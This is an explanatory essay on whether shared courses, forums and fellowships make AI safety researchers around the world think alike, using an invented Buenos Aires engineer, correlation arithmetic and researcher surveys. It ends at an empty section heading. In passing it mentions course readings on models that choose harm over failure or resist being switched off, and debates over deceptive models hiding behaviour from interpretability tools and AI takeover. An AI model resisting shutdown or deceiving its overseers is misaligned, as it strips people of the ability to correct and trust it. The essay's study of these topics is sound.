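# Whether shared courses, forums and fellowships make AI safety researchers around the world think alike

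## How people far from the hubs enter AI safety research, and the argument about it

AI safety research is work to prevent or reduce the harms that artificial intelligence causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this definition simple and appealing but argue that it doesn't match how people in the field talk, since many of them emphasize catastrophic risks. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that this young field had a few dozen people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, and credits much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training.

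AI safety organisations, funders and mentors cluster in hubs, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with Oxford and Cambridge nearby. People who live far from these hubs can still join the field because much of the early training happens online. People disagree about whether these newcomers bring different ideas with them. Some argue that the route into the field is so uniform that a researcher from Argentina or Kenya will end up thinking much like one from Berkeley.

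### One newcomer's way in

Lucía, an invented example, is a software engineer in Buenos Aires who has read about AI risk in the news and wants to work on it. She signs up for an online introductory course like those run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. For some weeks she does set readings and discusses them by video with other beginners. The readings lead her to LessWrong, a forum where many researchers post their work. Soon she is reading it most evenings and learning which names and arguments keep coming up.

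She also finds a local group of students and engineers who meet at the university, and two of them join her on a project. Over three months they repeat a published experiment on a small language model and post a write-up. It is the first work of hers that a stranger in Berkeley can judge her by.

With the project on her CV, Lucía applies for a fellowship, a selective programme of weeks or months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* compares the admission rate of one such programme, MATS, with Harvard's. She gets in and spends a summer abroad. When she then applies for jobs, it helps a lot that people in the hub now know her. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer it is much easier to take someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet".

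The entry route is the sequence of course, forum and fellowship by which many newcomers reach a research post. Real people take the steps in other orders or skip some, and a doctoral student may come in through a supervisor without ever seeing the course. Still, at several points in Lucía's story, people in or close to a hub shaped what came next for her, for example by writing the reading list or picking the fellows. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes moderators checking each first contribution to the forum by hand. The growth figures don't show how many researchers outside the hubs came in by this route, because they are totals with no breakdown by country or route.

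### The argument

Set out in full, the sceptical argument has three premises.

1. People in many countries enter AI safety research through the same few channels.
2. Those who come through resemble hub researchers in outlook, because someone selected them for it or because their views changed after entry.
3. The range of views in the hubs is narrow.

The conclusion is that researchers in new places add little variety to the field's beliefs, choice of problems and likely errors.

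The word "or" in premise 2 matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred people in Lucía's city finish the course and that twenty of them already hold hub views (the beliefs, priorities and ways of framing problems that are common in the hubs). A fellowship takes ten of the hundred. If the selectors favour applicants who sound sensible to them, eight of the ten might come from those twenty. Because of this selection effect, eight in ten fellows would hold hub views, compared with two in ten course graduates, even though nobody had changed her mind.

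If the selectors instead chose the ten fellows by lot, two might arrive with hub views and six more might adopt them over a summer among mentors and housemates. This is convergence, a change of views after entry, and it again leaves eight in ten with hub views. A survey on the last day of the programme would give the same result in both cases, so finding that fellows agree with their mentors doesn't show whether selection or convergence is responsible. The conclusion doesn't depend on which it is, because either alone would be enough to support premise 2. A critic who wants to refute the premise must show that the two together are weak.

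The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. If participants think alike purely because of selection, a programme could get other views by admitting other people. But if the cause is purely convergence, those people would come to share the same views too, and the programme would have to change what happens during the summer.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 without premise 1. Shared channels alone are a fairly weak reason to expect people to think alike, since people can read the same book and argue about it for years. Premise 1 limits the argument to researchers who entered the field through those channels. It excludes a researcher who came through a university robotics laboratory in Córdoba and never took the course or read the forum. If there are many such researchers, the conclusion holds only for the rest.

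Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. If hub researchers divide evenly among ten incompatible opinions about how AI is likely to go wrong, newcomers who resemble them as a group will too. Two recruits from Buenos Aires could then each resemble someone in Berkeley but disagree with each other about nearly everything, and there would be no particular reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. A sceptic could still object that the recruits bring no opinion that Berkeley lacks. That is a much milder complaint, because a field with ten competing opinions and more people working on each is hardly the uniformity that worried the sceptic.

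The phrase "in outlook" is also imprecise. A person may hold entirely orthodox beliefs about AI and still know how an Argentine ministry buys software, or notice that a model's safeguards fail in Rioplatense Spanish. If that knowledge leads her to a problem nobody in London had thought of, she has added variety of thought by the definition above. The sceptic therefore has to show that researchers choose similar problems and make similar errors, not just that they state similar beliefs.

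### Where the parts come from

No single published work seems to make this whole argument about geography. Its parts come from several sources, and most of the people who made them were arguing about something else.

The argument that shared reading makes AI safety researchers think alike appeared in a short July 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. The post's author had noticed that AI safety people often thought outsiders weren't worth talking to until they had absorbed the basic premises. In practice, this meant reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, and some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post argued that if people must agree with a set of mandatory readings to enter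 the field, it will be more homogeneous than it needs to be and its members will make correlated mistakes, meaning that they will tend to be wrong in the same direction because they share a source or training.

As an example, the post cited Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had re-examined the classic arguments for a sudden leap in AI. He found that they conflated two events: a jump to human-level AI, and a jump from there to something far beyond it. In his view, they overstated the chance of a catastrophic jump because they supported only the second and assumed the first. The post presented this as a sign that weak arguments had stood for years because too few people questioned the assumptions they all shared, and said that more such errors probably remained undiscovered.

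A shared error does more harm if nobody outside the circle checks the work. A little evidence on such checks comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. It found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. This was a pilot with one coder, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8 per cent. The finding is relevant to how errors survive, but it doesn't show where they come from, because Navaie did not ask where the papers' authors lived or how they had entered the field.

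The 2020 post raised the objection that other fields demand prior reading and are better for it. Biologists do not take seriously a colleague who quotes Lamarck, and people who derive their own physics from scratch are mostly cranks. Without common concepts, conversation is slower and newcomers waste time rediscovering what others already know. The post answered that AI safety is much younger than physics and has fewer testable facts to constrain it, so a persuasive blog post can change what people prepare for. This seems right about 2020. The argument is weaker where researchers can now run experiments on capable models, because tests there at least have a chance of exposing a mistaken idea.

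The post proposed letting machine learning researchers, evolutionary biologists, economists or philosophers think about the problem before anyone taught them the established concepts. Which country they came from didn't matter to the proposal. By that standard, an economist in Berkeley who had not read *Superintelligence* would be a better source of new ideas than Lucía.

Commenters on the post disputed its premise. One said that many active safety researchers, perhaps most, knew the views of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but agreed with only parts of them, so sharing those views could not be a condition of entry. Geoffrey Irving offered himself as a counterexample. He was then a safety researcher at DeepMind and is now, according to 80,000 Hours, chief scientist of a new alignment organisation called Resolution. He had started on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and disliked MIRI's approach,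 so he doubted that the field was as much of a "monoculture" as the post suggested. He thought he had brought a different set of tools, in particular a feel for numerical algorithms and for how a method behaves when its errors are small but real.

But Irving also wrote that he began thinking about safety in detail at the same time as he began working with others in the field, and that he had not held developed views for long before he had spent months talking to Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. He judged that most of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's intuitions were easy to repair to fit his own framework. So he skipped the reading list but quickly reached the same conversations, and came to regard the classic arguments as roughly sound. A sceptic could call that convergence, but it could equally be that the arguments are roughly sound and a capable person will see this from any starting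 point. Any attempt to treat agreement as a symptom of conformity faces this difficulty. The post's author replied that people like Irving were probably rare, but admitted that this was only an impression. Irving answered that part of his job was making more of them.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, describes the channels themselves more fully. It appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the internet-studies journal First Monday. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", one that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. According to the abstract given by Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP), they analysed four sites: AI forecasting,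 safety research, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice. They write in the introduction that they aim to provide "a rich analytical description" of this community.

This is good evidence that people in the field pass through common channels, but much weaker evidence that they think alike. A descriptive account like this can show how ideas travel, but it does not measure how far members agree. It also deliberately covers one community and leaves parallel ones, such as AI ethics, largely aside, so it cannot show that AI safety is more uniform than its neighbours. By definition, members of an epistemic community share values and methods, but they can still disagree about how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. Ahmed gave Hendrix (2024) an example in the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She kept meeting people in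 effective-altruist clothing who told her that they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

The way the paper was reviewed is also a reason for some caution. The editors told Hendrix that they had wanted the process to be supportive, and that contributors to the issue had reviewed one another's papers, many of which had been hard to publish elsewhere. The reviewers were mostly fellow critics of the AI industry, though that does not make the paper wrong.

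The claim that the hubs themselves are narrow rests mainly on opinion. Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is also one of the field's largest, argues that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, groupthink can pass for truth and a few ideas come to dominate. Its main example is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internals how it computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, has called that enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the leadership of the AI company Anthropic and on allied grantmakers. Because his organisation is itself in a hub, the example also shows open disagreement inside one. Eric Drexler, a long-standing writer on advanced AI, complains that the field has put its problems in "a dangerously narrow frame" by assuming that any sufficiently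 capable system will resemble an animal with a will to survive. By contrast, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with people in the field, found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected, though some interviewees listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes.

Few people in this debate explicitly connect it to geography. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum came close in a discussion of politics, remarking that recruits from Ghana who have already adopted Silicon Valley's values do not add much political diversity. Ahmed, in the same podcast interview, spoke of the "hegemonic influence" of the United States, and to a lesser extent Britain, over how other countries approach AI, and warned that American ideas cause problems when people apply them to other places. She was talking about governments and the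 policies they import. She did not discuss whether a researcher who grew up in one of those countries, took the course and won the fellowship still thinks differently from their mentors.

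## What variety of thought is, and how much of it the hubs have

Variety of thought means differences in what researchers believe, which problems they choose and which mistakes they are likely to make. Similar backgrounds can cause similar thinking, but they are a separate kind of narrowness. Anyone testing the claim that the hubs are narrow first has to say which kind is meant.

### Four kinds of variety

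Each kind of variety can exist without the others. For example, ten engineers from ten countries might finish the same online course. Afterwards, they might all expect advanced AI systems to seek power and all test chatbots for deception with the same set of questions, which has a flaw none of them has noticed. The group would have plenty of variety of origin but hardly any other kind.

Two colleagues grew up in the same town, studied at the same university and share an interpretability project. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. They disagree about the risk, but they work on the same problem, and a bug in their shared code would mislead them both.

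Five researchers who agree about everything to do with AI might still work on different problems, so that one studies the theft of models and another studies chatbots that give dangerous chemistry advice. They differ only in their choice of problem, so all five would share any mistake in their picture of the risks.

Variety in likely errors is the hardest kind to see. Two forecasters from the same city might both say that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035. One bases that date on chip data showing the growth in computing power, the other on records of how long a task AI systems can finish unaided. A mistake in the chip data would mislead only the first forecaster, so their errors are largely independent even though their answers are identical. Conversely, two forecasters can give dates ten years apart while relying on the same chip data, so a single correction would move both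 dates in the same direction.

### What agreement shows

Suppose a group in Nairobi and a group in Santiago have never had any contact. Each studies whether a common safety test misses a certain dangerous behaviour and concludes that it does. Now suppose instead that both groups reached this conclusion because the same essay persuaded them. An outsider who sees only the conclusions can't tell these cases apart, but the groups' agreement is stronger evidence in the first case.

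Agreement between two groups is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and a group working alone gets such questions right four times in five. Two independent groups both answer "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the answer is yes, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is no. Their agreement therefore makes the odds of "yes" 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If both groups instead adopt the answer of the essay's author, who is also right four times in five, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, the same as if only one group had answered.

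A high rate of agreement can mean homogenization, or it can mean that several capable people looked at the same facts. In this example, the essay readers agree every time, while the independent groups agree on 68 per cent of questions. But if the independent groups were right 95 per cent of the time, they would agree on about 90 per cent of questions without having spoken to each other.

When everyone is right four times in five, two independent groups are both wrong on 4 per cent of questions, while the essay readers are both wrong on 20 per cent. Observing this difference requires questions whose answers are already known, and AI safety has few of these for its largest claims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts from many countries, lists misalignment and the centralization of power among the risks that have no historical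 base rates, which makes experts' estimates especially hard to check.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a real example of the same puzzle. Its contributors, who come from across the world, report a high level of agreement on what research AI safety needs, though not on how to rank it. They may agree because the priorities are sensible, or because many of them learned the priorities from the same few people. The document would contain a lot of agreement in either case, because the contributors set out to summarize points of agreement.

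### Counting independent judgements

Real groups usually fall between the strangers and the essay readers. Their members share some sources and argue with them, and each person adds a few ideas of their own. A little algebra shows how much a group loses when its sources partly overlap.

Suppose n researchers each estimate the same quantity, such as the year in which AI could do most office work. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, σ². Any two researchers' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

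The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted once in each order. There are n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n−1)ρ]

An average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

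m = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

This m, the effective number of independent judgements, is the number of fully independent people whose average judgement would be as reliable as that of the actual, correlated group.

With ρ = 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 and a hundred count as about 3.3. A thousand still count as about 3.3, because m can never exceed 1/ρ. Most of the benefit of a larger group therefore comes from the first ten people.

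Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is private. Averaging people's estimates cancels the private parts but leaves the shared part. If everybody learned from one textbook that chips improve faster than they really do, averaging in more people's estimates would not correct that mistake.

Now suppose the hundred people are split evenly between two regions. Let w be the correlation between two people in the same region and b the correlation between two people in different regions. Each person has 49 colleagues in their own region and 50 in the other, so (n−1)ρ becomes 49w + 50b, and the effective number is 100/(1 + 49w + 50b).

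| Group | Correlation within a region | Correlation between regions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people in one region | 0.3 | none to count | 3.2 |
| Two regions of 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Two regions of 50 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| Two regions of 50 | 0.3 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 100 people in one region | 0.1 | none to count | 9.2 |

Adding a second region whose people make the same errors as the first doubles the headcount but adds almost nothing to the effective number. If the second region's errors are mostly unrelated to the first's, the effective number rises from 3.2 to 5.5. In these terms, the sceptic's complaint about Lucía and her fellow recruits is that b is nearly as large as w, which can be true even if Buenos Aires and Berkeley disagree about some things.

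The bottom row shows that a single region whose members think fairly independently does better than two entirely unconnected regions whose members think like their neighbours. So besides recruiting abroad, a field that wants to reduce correlated error can get people who already work in a hub to rely less on one another.

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody appears to have published a value of ρ, w or b for AI safety researchers, and 0.3 is a convenient figure for showing the arithmetic. The formula also assumes everyone is equally accurate. If newcomers make larger errors than veterans, they help less than the table shows.

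A bigger limitation is that much of research isn't averaging. The formula is a fair guide when a field does something like pooling its members' judgements, for example to decide whether a model is safe to release. But finding a better way to test the model takes only one person with the right idea. A single newcomer with an unusual background may therefore contribute far more than the formula implies, though a hundred such newcomers may also produce nothing.

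### Counting topics

For choice of problem there is a similar measure. A bare count of topics is misleading, because a field with four topics may have nearly everyone working on one of them. The usual remedy is to take the share of researchers on each topic, multiply it by its own natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign. This is the entropy of the shares, and its exponential is an effective number of topics:

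Effective number of topics = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four topics with a quarter of the researchers each count as exactly four. If the shares are instead 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the large topic contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each small one contributes 0.23. The total is 0.94, so the four topics count as the exponential of that, about 2.6. Losing one of the small topics would hardly change how people in the field spend their days, and the measure reflects this.

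*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) provides rough figures for the real shares. It lists 67 active technical organisations with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff and sorts them into 17 categories. The formula gives about seven effective topics for that table. Four categories hold 82 per cent of the staff: miscellaneous (190 people), interpretability (122), evaluations of models (100) and the safety of large language models (82). Eight people in active organisations still work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems.

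The figure of seven depends heavily on how the table's compiler drew the categories. "Miscellaneous" is the largest, and it includes topics as different as scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and defences against hostile inputs. If it were split into five topics of equal size, the effective number would be about 12. The compiler also put each organisation into a single category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability. The staff numbers are the compiler's estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

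The table gives no locations, so the figure describes the whole field and can't show whether the hubs are narrower than the rest. Crowding also isn't a sign of conformity in itself. Many researchers might work on evaluations because everyone else does, or because governments and companies badly need them.

### How AI might go wrong, and what to do about it

The third premise is about the hubs' range of views. Some of the best descriptive evidence on it is now rather old. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked each what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, how to prevent one and what mistakes the field had made.

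They disagreed on major questions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be a language model with improvements, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two rejected it. One of those two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand what a user means, and thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had told it to.

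Others worried about different disasters. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and the chance of a permanent, extreme concentration of wealth and power at around 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that couldn't follow society's rules would spread through banking and law until people stopped trusting those institutions and the economy broke down. On policy, seven interviewees favoured regulation and two were unenthusiastic. Three thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause.

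McLean warned that his counts are minimums, since he didn't raise every subject with every person. The eight who neither accepted nor rejected the takeover story don't necessarily doubt it. His method probably brought out more disagreement than a random sample would have. He chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, and he told them to answer from their own picture of the world without deferring to others, which may have made them sound more independent than they are at work. But nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so he missed people at both ends of the range of opinion.

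More recent polls also show wide disagreement, at least on some questions. In 2026 CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements on a scale from −5 to +5. The panel split most on whether extra work to prevent suffering on a vast scale matters more than extra work to prevent existential catastrophe. The standard deviation of their answers was 3.2, about the same as if the answers had been spread evenly across all eleven points. But CaML says the panel probably cares more about animals and vast suffering than most alignment researchers do. Some respondents also interpreted the key terms differently, which may explain part of the spread.

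Answers can differ for reasons other than error. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* separates disagreements over who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could in principle settle, from disagreements over who should be responsible for it, which depend on values. The formula for independent judgements applies only to factual disagreements, because averaging cannot cancel out differences in what people want.

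There is more agreement about which research looks promising. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for their company, AE Studio, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, then about ways of training and correcting present-day models, then about plans to have AI solve the alignment problem, and least about theoretical work. They also predicted this ranking accurately when asked what their colleagues thought.

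O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, recruited quite differently and got a similar result. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in the survey's 105 technical areas. The 53 who took part rated only the areas they knew. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and practical work again ranked above theory.

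This resembles the two groups in Nairobi and Santiago, but the resemblance may not mean much. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress, and they acknowledge that this puts slow, expensive research at a disadvantage. Theory would tend to score badly whatever people thought of it. Many areas had only a handful of raters, and the top-ranked area got a perfect score for importance from three people. Both surveys also drew on people already active in the field, who may well have read each other's work.

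Researchers who favour the same work don't all have the same hopes for it. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction among McLean's interviewees, with six in favour and two against. Evan Hubinger thought it essential because he saw no other way to rule out that a model was deceiving people. Ajeya Cotra wanted relatively more effort on tests of a model's outward behaviour, which she thought could deliver most of what was needed. When CaML opened its polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, 84 per cent agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, but the panel of researchers was almost evenly divided.

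### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Berg and colleagues asked respondents for their own views and then asked them to guess the views of the community as a whole. The guesses were good on research directions but badly off on several other questions, which bears on how far to trust complaints about conformity.

Most respondents in 2024 did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also thought the community saw safety research and work on more capable AI as incompatible, when most members rejected that idea. They overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their colleagues valued high intelligence over qualities such as a strong work ethic.

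So researchers can attribute to their community a view that most of its members don't hold. This is a reason to be cautious about insiders' reports that everyone around them thinks alike. It also means that a newcomer who defers to what she takes to be the general opinion may be adopting a view that most of her colleagues don't share.

Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees called the field too insular, but much of their criticism was about its poor relations with outsiders. Some wanted closer ties with AI ethics or universities, and others wanted more attention to the social sciences or less jargon. These complaints don't show that researchers think alike, since a group can neglect outsiders and still disagree internally. The four interviewees who complained of too little independent thought came closer to the sceptic's claim. They thought that many people adopt the views of a small elite such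 as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom.

Yet nine interviewees thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose writings the 2020 forum post described as mandatory reading. By 2024, more than half of a group of experts who took the risk seriously were willing to criticize that reliance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had to accept those writings to belong.

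We can't tell from the AE Studio survey whether geography matters. Berg and colleagues found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, so the sample over-represents people who use one of the channels this report examines. More than half the respondents were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and only four people called themselves conservative. Some worked outside the hubs, for example at Dalhousie University in Canada. The questionnaire covered whether people lived in a city, a suburb or somewhere more remote, but the write-up doesn't compare countries, or hub researchers with others. AE Studio pursues neglected approaches to alignment, as Berg and colleagues say openly, so it had an interest in one of the survey's main findings, that researchers doubt the field covers the plausible approaches well.

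### Companies and universities

In recent evidence, researchers divide most clearly by employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI systems will take over AI research and, by building better versions of themselves, set off an "intelligence explosion" of ever faster progress.

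Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. All the company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly at work. One academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

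Participants also told Field and colleagues that people with similar affiliations tend to think similarly. A group with a high w would look like this, with the company or university in place of the region, but the pattern doesn't show how the resemblance arose. Selection could contribute, since company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. People could also change their minds after they arrive. Company researchers described managers who encourage talk about an intelligence explosion, and academics described a culture in which doubt earns respect.

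This division doesn't separate the hubs from everywhere else, which matters for the sceptic's argument. The participants included people from Berkeley and Stanford, both in the Bay Area. One Stanford doctoral student doubted that current language models could have the kind of idea that changes a field, but expected AI to find more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. Still, a company that wants to include a group with a different outlook in its deliberations could apparently start by inviting people from a campus an hour's drive away.

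Views may also differ between countries. A professor from China had mentioned an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and said people there didn't think it possible. Participants with a European perspective, particularly from Germany and Britain, described similar doubts and contrasted them with the mindset of Silicon Valley. If that is right, the two main hubs may think differently, since one of them is London. Field and colleagues call this part of their findings speculative, and it is based on very few people.

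The same caution applies to the whole study. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to an interview, and ten of those came through personal recommendations or contacts from the MATS fellowship. Field alone developed the themes he used to sort the answers, and an AI system classified some of the positions. Many participants were general AI researchers, so the division between companies and universities may be weaker or stronger among safety researchers.

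The studies of the field also have people and backers in common. MATS funded the interviews by Field and colleagues, and BlueDot Impact supported CaML's polls. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2026 study, was among McLean's interviewees, and Cameron Berg, who led the AE Studio survey, sat on CaML's panel. These ties make the four studies somewhat weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. They don't discredit the findings, though, and insiders who report disagreement are at least not favouring the view that the field thinks alike.

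### Disputes inside a shared frame

A sceptic can accept all this disagreement and still call it shallow. Theologians of one church may argue fiercely about doctrine without doubting that God exists. The objection has some force, because the questions in these studies limited what people could answer. McLean asked his interviewees to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to say how. Berg and colleagues had people rate research directions from an existing review of the field. Someone who thought the whole field was looking in the wrong place could express that only by refusing to answer.

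We can tell whether a dispute is about the frame by asking whether both sides would accept the same result as progress. Hubinger and Cotra would both welcome a reliable way to catch a deceptive model, but they disagree about which method will provide it. The dispute over automated AI research looks similar. In 22 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, the participant discussed milestones or evidence that could change their view, such as an AI system that works alone for 40 hours or writes 10,000 lines of correct code. People who can name such evidence have a good deal in common, although Field and colleagues argue that companies and universities also differ in how they weigh evidence and which risks they consider.

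Hadfield's disagreement is more fundamental. She told McLean that many safety researchers wrongly picture human values as a list that everyone can agree on, whereas social scientists see norms as the product of how people deal with one another. Many alignment researchers would consider a model that perfectly obeyed its instructions a success, but it wouldn't solve the problem she describes. Belrose wants powerful models to be freely available so that an elite can't monopolize them, but another of McLean's interviewees regarded the misuse of such models as an existential threat and would try to prevent their free release.

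So at least some disputes among McLean's experts are about the frame, though probably a minority. Nearly all of the experts believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should work to prevent it. This agreement is weak support for premise 3, because McLean selected for the belief when he chose whom to approach, and because people who work to reduce a danger naturally think it is real, just as cardiologists agree that heart disease matters.

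The more troubling possibility is that researchers share an assumption that nobody states because it underlies the positions they argue about. Daniel Filan suggested a possible example to McLean. Not long before, he said, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. When language models arrived, people expected general intelligence to come from those instead. He wondered whether they were making the same mistake again.

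Filan may be wrong about language models. But if he is right, a researcher who expects human-level AI within five years and one who expects it in thirty are making the same mistake, provided both are picturing a larger language model. In a survey of forecasts, the two would still appear to disagree widely.

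## Introductory courses used around the world

Newcomers in different countries could pick up the same unstated assumption from an introductory course, because for many of them it is the first organised account of the field. The best-known courses come from BlueDot Impact. *Technical AI Safety*, the page advertising its course for engineers and scientists, calls BlueDot Impact's courses "the main entry point" into AI safety.

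### From Cambridge reading groups to San Francisco

BlueDot Impact's courses are free and online, but the organization has always been based in an AI safety hub. According to its *About us*, it started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, moved to London in 2023 and shifted its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. Most of its staff now work in London and San Francisco. It ran its first AI safety course in 2022 with 400 participants, trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had trained more than 10,000 by 2026.

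The reading list was at first largely the choice of one person, Richard Ngo, who compiled and maintained the syllabus in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*. He told people who already knew a text to pick a substitute from the further readings. BlueDot Impact now runs four courses, on AGI strategy, technical safety, the governance of advanced AI and biosecurity. It says most people start with AGI Strategy and then specialise.

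### One unit, step by step

Suppose Lucía, the engineer from Buenos Aires, is taking Technical AI Safety over six weeks and has reached the unit on detecting danger. The unit covers evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do and tends to do.

A participant in BlueDot Impact's course has two to three hours of reading and writing to do before the *Unit 3* meeting. The unit has four core texts on evaluations, which should take about 40 minutes to read. One calls for a science of evaluations, and another argues that a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. The third is about models that choose harm over failure. The last is about whether models that resisted being switched off were showing self-preservation or had received ambiguous instructions. The participant then does written exercises. Nine optional texts cover subjects from cyberattacks to political persuasion.

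Next, the student picks one of four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta) and spends about an hour on how it tests its models. If she picks Anthropic, BlueDot Impact's three core texts all come from the company itself. They are its policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards and its published reports on two models. She learns a lot about how Anthropic sees the problem but would have to look elsewhere for an outsider's opinion.

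Finally, she joins about eight other learners on Zoom for two hours. BlueDot forms the groups by availability, so hers might include a student in Toronto and a civil servant in Lisbon. A facilitator, whom BlueDot describes as an AI safety expert, answers technical questions and challenges the learners' assumptions.

The written work probably preserves some independent thinking, since each person has to choose an answer before hearing the others. In the discussion, eight beginners may accept what the one expert thinks, or the expert may expose a weak argument that all eight had accepted.

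### How the material spreads

BlueDot Impact's courses also reach people outside its own groups, because anyone can run an independent version without asking. Groups can copy and adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, provided that they credit BlueDot and advertise the course under a different name. The discussion documents set the agenda of each meeting. The one BlueDot wrote for its 2024 alignment course goes session by session, starting with an icebreaker, so groups that don't know of each other can discuss the same questions.

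Starting a group requires few credentials or resources. In summer 2026, Dillan posted *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, offering to take people through the whole course in five days, one unit a day, in two groups on Zoom. He had no connection with BlueDot and described his background as non-technical.

Joining the network around the course is harder than getting the syllabus. A local organiser can ask to run an official cohort, but every participant must pass BlueDot Impact's normal application review, and the cohort can't go ahead if too few do. Official students are therefore already a selected group when the course begins. They get a certificate, career support and access to BlueDot's online community. BlueDot also asks independent groups to tell it about standout participants, and it looks for promising people during its own courses so that it can introduce them to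 employers and fellowships. A student in an unofficial group may therefore do the same reading as a student in an official one without meeting anyone who could hire her.

AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), goes further in supplying local groups. In ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, local organisers had to advertise the course and look for facilitators, while ENAIS handled applications, scheduling and the online infrastructure. Participants met weekly in groups of five to ten and all followed one curriculum. ENAIS reported that 54 per cent of participants in recent cohorts had finished. For a longer course in 2025, it had reported a completion rate of 63 per cent from earlier rounds. Estimates of how many people these courses have influenced should account for the large minority who drop out.

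The courses also prepare people for later training. ML4Good (2026) runs free eight-day residential camps for about 20 people each. It plans four in Britain and France between September and October 2026, followed by another in East Asia. It teaches in English and looks for applicants who have taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course. BlueDot says it designed its technical course to make people strong candidates for fellowships such as MATS.

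### Where the readings come from

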